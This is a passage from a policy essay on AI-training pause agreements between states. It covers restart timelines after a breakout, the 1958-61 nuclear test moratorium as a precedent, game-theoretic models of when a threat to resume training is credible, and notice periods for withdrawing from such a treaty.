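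The violator's head start makes even this difficult. If its run takes T days on N chips, and another state with equally good methods starts d days later, that state needs N × T / (T − d) chips to finish at the same time. In the earlier example of a 145-day run on 100,000 H100s, governments get the first sign on day 60 and decide on day 91. A state that starts its own run that day needs about 270,000 H100s. Two more weeks of preparation raise that to about 360,000. A violator with 500,000 H100s would finish in 29 days, before a restart on this schedule could begin.

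### What has to be ready

If a cap limits only the size of training runs, the chips stay in working data centres, mostly running finished models for customers. A government could switch them to training within days by taking capacity away from those customers. If the agreement had slowed the data links between groups of chips, technicians would first have to restore the links' speed. Working data centres also already have power, whereas a closed site may have lost its grid connection to another user.

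If the agreement allows it, a state can store its model weights at little cost. A state that had deleted its best model would have to train it again. Retraining a 10^26 FLOP model would take six days on 500,000 H100s or 29 days on 100,000.

Keeping staff is harder. Engineers who have not trained a large model for years lose practice or take other jobs, although permitted safety research might keep some of them together. A government also needs the legal power to lift its ban. Private companies own most American AI chips, so the US government would have to decide which companies may train, what they may build and who compensates the customers they drop. A law passed along with the agreement could settle these questions beforehand. Nobody seems to have published a plan for these preparations.

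There are better figures for buildings. According to Epoch AI data cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take 12. The table's times for closed data centres come from these figures, and its last row uses Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more. The other times are rough guesses.

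| What the cap leaves in place | What a restart needs | Time before training starts |
|---|---|---|
| Working data centres, with a limit on run size | an order, staff and stored weights | days to weeks |
| Monitored data centres with slowed links | the same, and faster links | weeks to months |
| Chips in storage, data centres closed | buildings and power | 4 to 12 months |
| Chip factories, but no chips | new chips, buildings and power | a year or more |
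| Neither chips nor factories | a new supply chain | 10 years or more |

### A fast restart and a fast breakout

Anything that lets a state restart quickly would also let it break out quickly. Suppose two states with equal chips and skill can both start training immediately. In the example, the violator finishes 91 days before the other state, which needed that long to detect the violation and decide to resume. If both had to spend a year rebuilding first, the gap would still be 91 days. Keeping everything ready therefore gives a state no advantage over an equal that has also done so. If both dismantle instead, everyone has another year to stop the breakout by other means.

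Hidden chips change this, because a state that had honestly dismantled its data centres might face a rival with 100,000 secret H100s. If the state ordered new data centres on day 91 and they took four months to build, it would start training about two months after the rival had finished. This delay is a good reason to keep a reserve of chips. But a reserve of 270,000 H100s, which would let the state finish training at about the same time as the rival if it were ready on day 91, could also complete the example run in 54 days if its owner decided to cheat.

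Under Plan A, computing power keeps growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume at a higher speed. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said the racers might then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. By Gan's rule, that would make research about three to ten times as fast. Kokotajlo therefore wants data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, which would also slow a state that restarts in self-defence. Scher and colleagues mention the option of moving key infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew.

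A government could prepare to resume development without breaching a limit on training, for instance by recalling engineers and copying stored weights to a large data centre. It could reverse these steps if the alarm proved false. But the other side's inspectors might see them and conclude that the accusation was a pretext for a breakout.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The closest precedent is the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. In August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union tested until 3 November, then stopped. Neither side had inspectors in the other's country. Eisenhower ended the formal commitment in December 1959 but promised to give notice before any test. On 3 January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the West did, according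 to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. American intelligence knew of the announcement in advance, and the White House replied about two hours later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. But the Soviets had been preparing in secret for many months, as President Kennedy said in a televised address the following March (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962).

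| Date | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1961 | First Soviet test | 2 |
| 5 September | Kennedy authorises underground tests | 6 |
| 15 September | First American underground test | 16 |
| 2 November | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 64 |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy authorises the atmospheric tests | 184 |
| 25 April | First American atmospheric test | 238 |

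The Soviet series was over by early November, before the United States had begun to test in the atmosphere. Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, counts 45 explosions in 65 days, while the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives 31.

William Ogle had helped to run American nuclear tests since 1945, and the US Department of Energy published his history for officials who might have to restart testing. After 1958, the United States dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. Planners worked towards being able to test in Nevada within 90 days, but in mid-1960 they shifted the effort to research on detecting underground explosions. For the atmospheric tests, the government had to assemble a new task force and arrange to use Christmas Island, in the Pacific.

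Part of the delay was political. Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted atmospheric tests, but his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the country would be safe without them for the time being, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy took two months to order preparations. These took nearly six months and continued at full speed while officials reviewed the plans, so the missing facilities probably caused more of the delay than the debate did.

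The delay did little lasting harm. Kennedy said the Soviet tests alone had not given Moscow nuclear superiority, although its laboratories could work with the data for two or three years. The United States therefore had years to respond, whereas a state facing a 145-day training run would have had no time left.

Kennedy also used the restart to bargain. He offered to cancel the atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union signed a verified test ban before they began in late April. It did not, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

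### The safeguards of 1963

In his March 1962 address, Kennedy rejected the idea of another uninspected moratorium during which American testers would remain on standby. He said that the best scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place, and that the staff of large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break the agreement. His government had studied the idea and found it impossible.

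The 1963 treaty partly avoided this problem because it allowed underground tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, still feared that the country would lower its guard. They supported the treaty on four conditions, which Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, reproduces:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep nuclear scientists
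- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

Kennedy promised the Senate's leaders in writing that he would meet these conditions. This won over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The readiness to test in the atmosphere did not last, because it was expensive and underground tests turned out to be more useful than expected. In 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement from prompt resumption to a "basic capability". By 1985, according to the foreword to Ogle's history, underground testing was maintaining only a small fraction of what atmospheric tests would require. In 1993 Congress prohibited spending on the capability.

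Permitted training runs could keep AI developers in practice, as underground tests did for weapons scientists. But those tests also let American weapons keep improving under the 1963 treaty. In 1971 a Pentagon official said that without the tests since 1963, the country's newest missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. Generous limits on permitted runs would let training methods improve too, which would shorten the time needed for the next breakout. The MIRI draft restricts research to prevent this, so its parties would have fewer people ready to restart development.

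### When a threat to restart is credible

Gan asks whether a government that discovers a breakout would really want to restart. A restart recovers some strategic value, because the government again has a chance of controlling the most advanced AI. It also costs money and adds a second dangerous project. The threat is credible only if the value recovered exceeds the added cost and risk:

(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

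Here p₁ is the risk of catastrophe when one country advances and p₂ the risk when both do. Z is the value of control over AI, and χ is the share of control a country expects from a race. Y is the value of survival, not counting any control over AI, c is the cost of developing AI, and d is the cost of pausing.

In Gan's example, control is worth 4 and each country expects half of it. If both advance, they have a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so a restart recovers 0.6 × 0.5 × 4, or 1.2, in strategic value. Development costs 0.6 more than pausing. The restart also raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, which lowers the expected value of survival by 0.2 because survival alone is worth 1. The government restarts because the 1.2 it recovers exceeds the combined loss of 0.8. If it valued control at 2 instead of 4, it would recover only 0.6 and would rather wait.

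These risks are much lower than those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At 80%, the formula gives a recovered value of only 0.4, less than the extra cost of development alone. The leader would then rather keep waiting than resume development, so discovery has no consequences for the follower and no amount of monitoring can deter it. With the example's other values, the threat to resume deters the follower only if a race has less than about a 53% chance of ending in catastrophe.

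Safety research during the pause gradually solves this problem. In the model, a year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. After 6.1 months, a race is survivable enough for the threat to resume development to be credible. Until then, the parties would need some other response to deter a breakout.

If development at full speed carries a lower risk, of 25%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But avoiding a race is then worth less to the countries, so they will pay for less monitoring. The agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the assumed cost of monitoring, or until month 5.3 at half that cost.

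### Protection or a second danger

The case for restarting is strongest if the danger is domination by whoever gets advanced AI first. Restarting gives a state a chance to keep up and reduces the risk that it loses its independence. If the danger is the technology itself, a restart adds another project that might escape control. A government that shares MIRI's fears would rather disable the violator's programme than restart its own, despite the risk of war. A rival that knew this would not take its threat to restart seriously.

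A restart need not mean an all-out race, however. Gan calculates that a leader could stay ahead of a racing follower by putting only about 0.86% of its computing power into making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. That small share is enough because the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, and the follower learns nothing more from the leader once it catches up. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe from either project while the follower races.

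| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Puts 2.5% of its computing power into capability research | 57% |
| Puts 5% into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% |
| Slows whenever the estimated monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The ceiling does so badly because it slows the leader late, when both countries have highly capable AI and each extra month is dangerous. A government that restarted AI development under safety rules written for peacetime might therefore do worse than one that raced.

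All these percentages rest on Gan's stated assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Under this assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If the slower country's project instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the chance is still 79% with the same pause. The calculation also assumes that the leader is well ahead. If the two countries were level, one that restarted slowly would fall behind.

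### Notice periods and planned exits

A state that restarts within an agreement's rules may have to give notice first. The MIRI draft, using a formula from nuclear treaties, lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the others certify that it can no longer develop dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues explain that a party that leaves gives up its right to AI infrastructure, and that the others may act against it if it resumes dangerous work. The draft therefore treats a restart in self-defence much like a breakout. That makes sense if any superintelligence would be fatal, but a government that mainly feared its rival would hesitate to sign.

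Finke proposes a looser arrangement for an agreement between the NATO countries and China, in which members could withdraw at four months' notice. This is meant to give them time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took four months. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would have no withdrawal clause. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice and was relatively successful, while withdrawals from other treaties caused disputes.

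Even a four-month notice period is too long to answer a breakout by another member. If a government gave notice on day 91 of the 145-day run, it could not resume its own development until about day 210, after the run had ended. General treaty law lets a state suspend an agreement that another party has seriously breached, but others may dispute the breach. In July 1963 the U.S. State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* warned that it might be hard to justify leaving a test ban even with evidence Washington considered conclusive. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by waiving the notice period when, for example, a party expels inspectors.

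Finke would also plan the agreement's end from the start. It would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the limit. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But a fixed end date lets companies that expect the limits to lapse spend the last years preparing to race.

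A planned end to the pause can also protect a leader even if no alarm is raised, as long as the pause ends before a secret project catches up. But catching up takes at most 12 months in Gan's main example, so a five-year pause would protect the leader this way only against secret projects that start near its end.

### Objections to Plan A as a bargain

Under Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China could each destroy the other's computing power if it accepted the same damage in return. A critic on a forum objects that this deal is incomplete because it has no procedure for settling disputes short of that destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve of the work, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain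 and threaten each other until both sides accept a ban.

Governments usually sign agreements to get something more predictable than that. Like Wildeford and Delaney, the critic points out that AI progress gives no signal as clear as a missile launch. Each side would also worry that the other might destroy the computers for unrelated reasons. China could gain from mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, and Chinese leaders might fear an unstable American president.

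One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that openness about research combined with this mutual threat would still be a significant improvement on the present situation, and that they would adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Such a procedure might include a limited right to restart, under which a state that proved a breach could raise its own training limit by a set amount. This would give the state a response stronger than protest but short of destruction. The two sides would still need to agree on who decides whether a breach has been proven.

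The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. The United States has a lead of perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in areas such as batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and may not believe that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive. The author accepts that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but argues that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.
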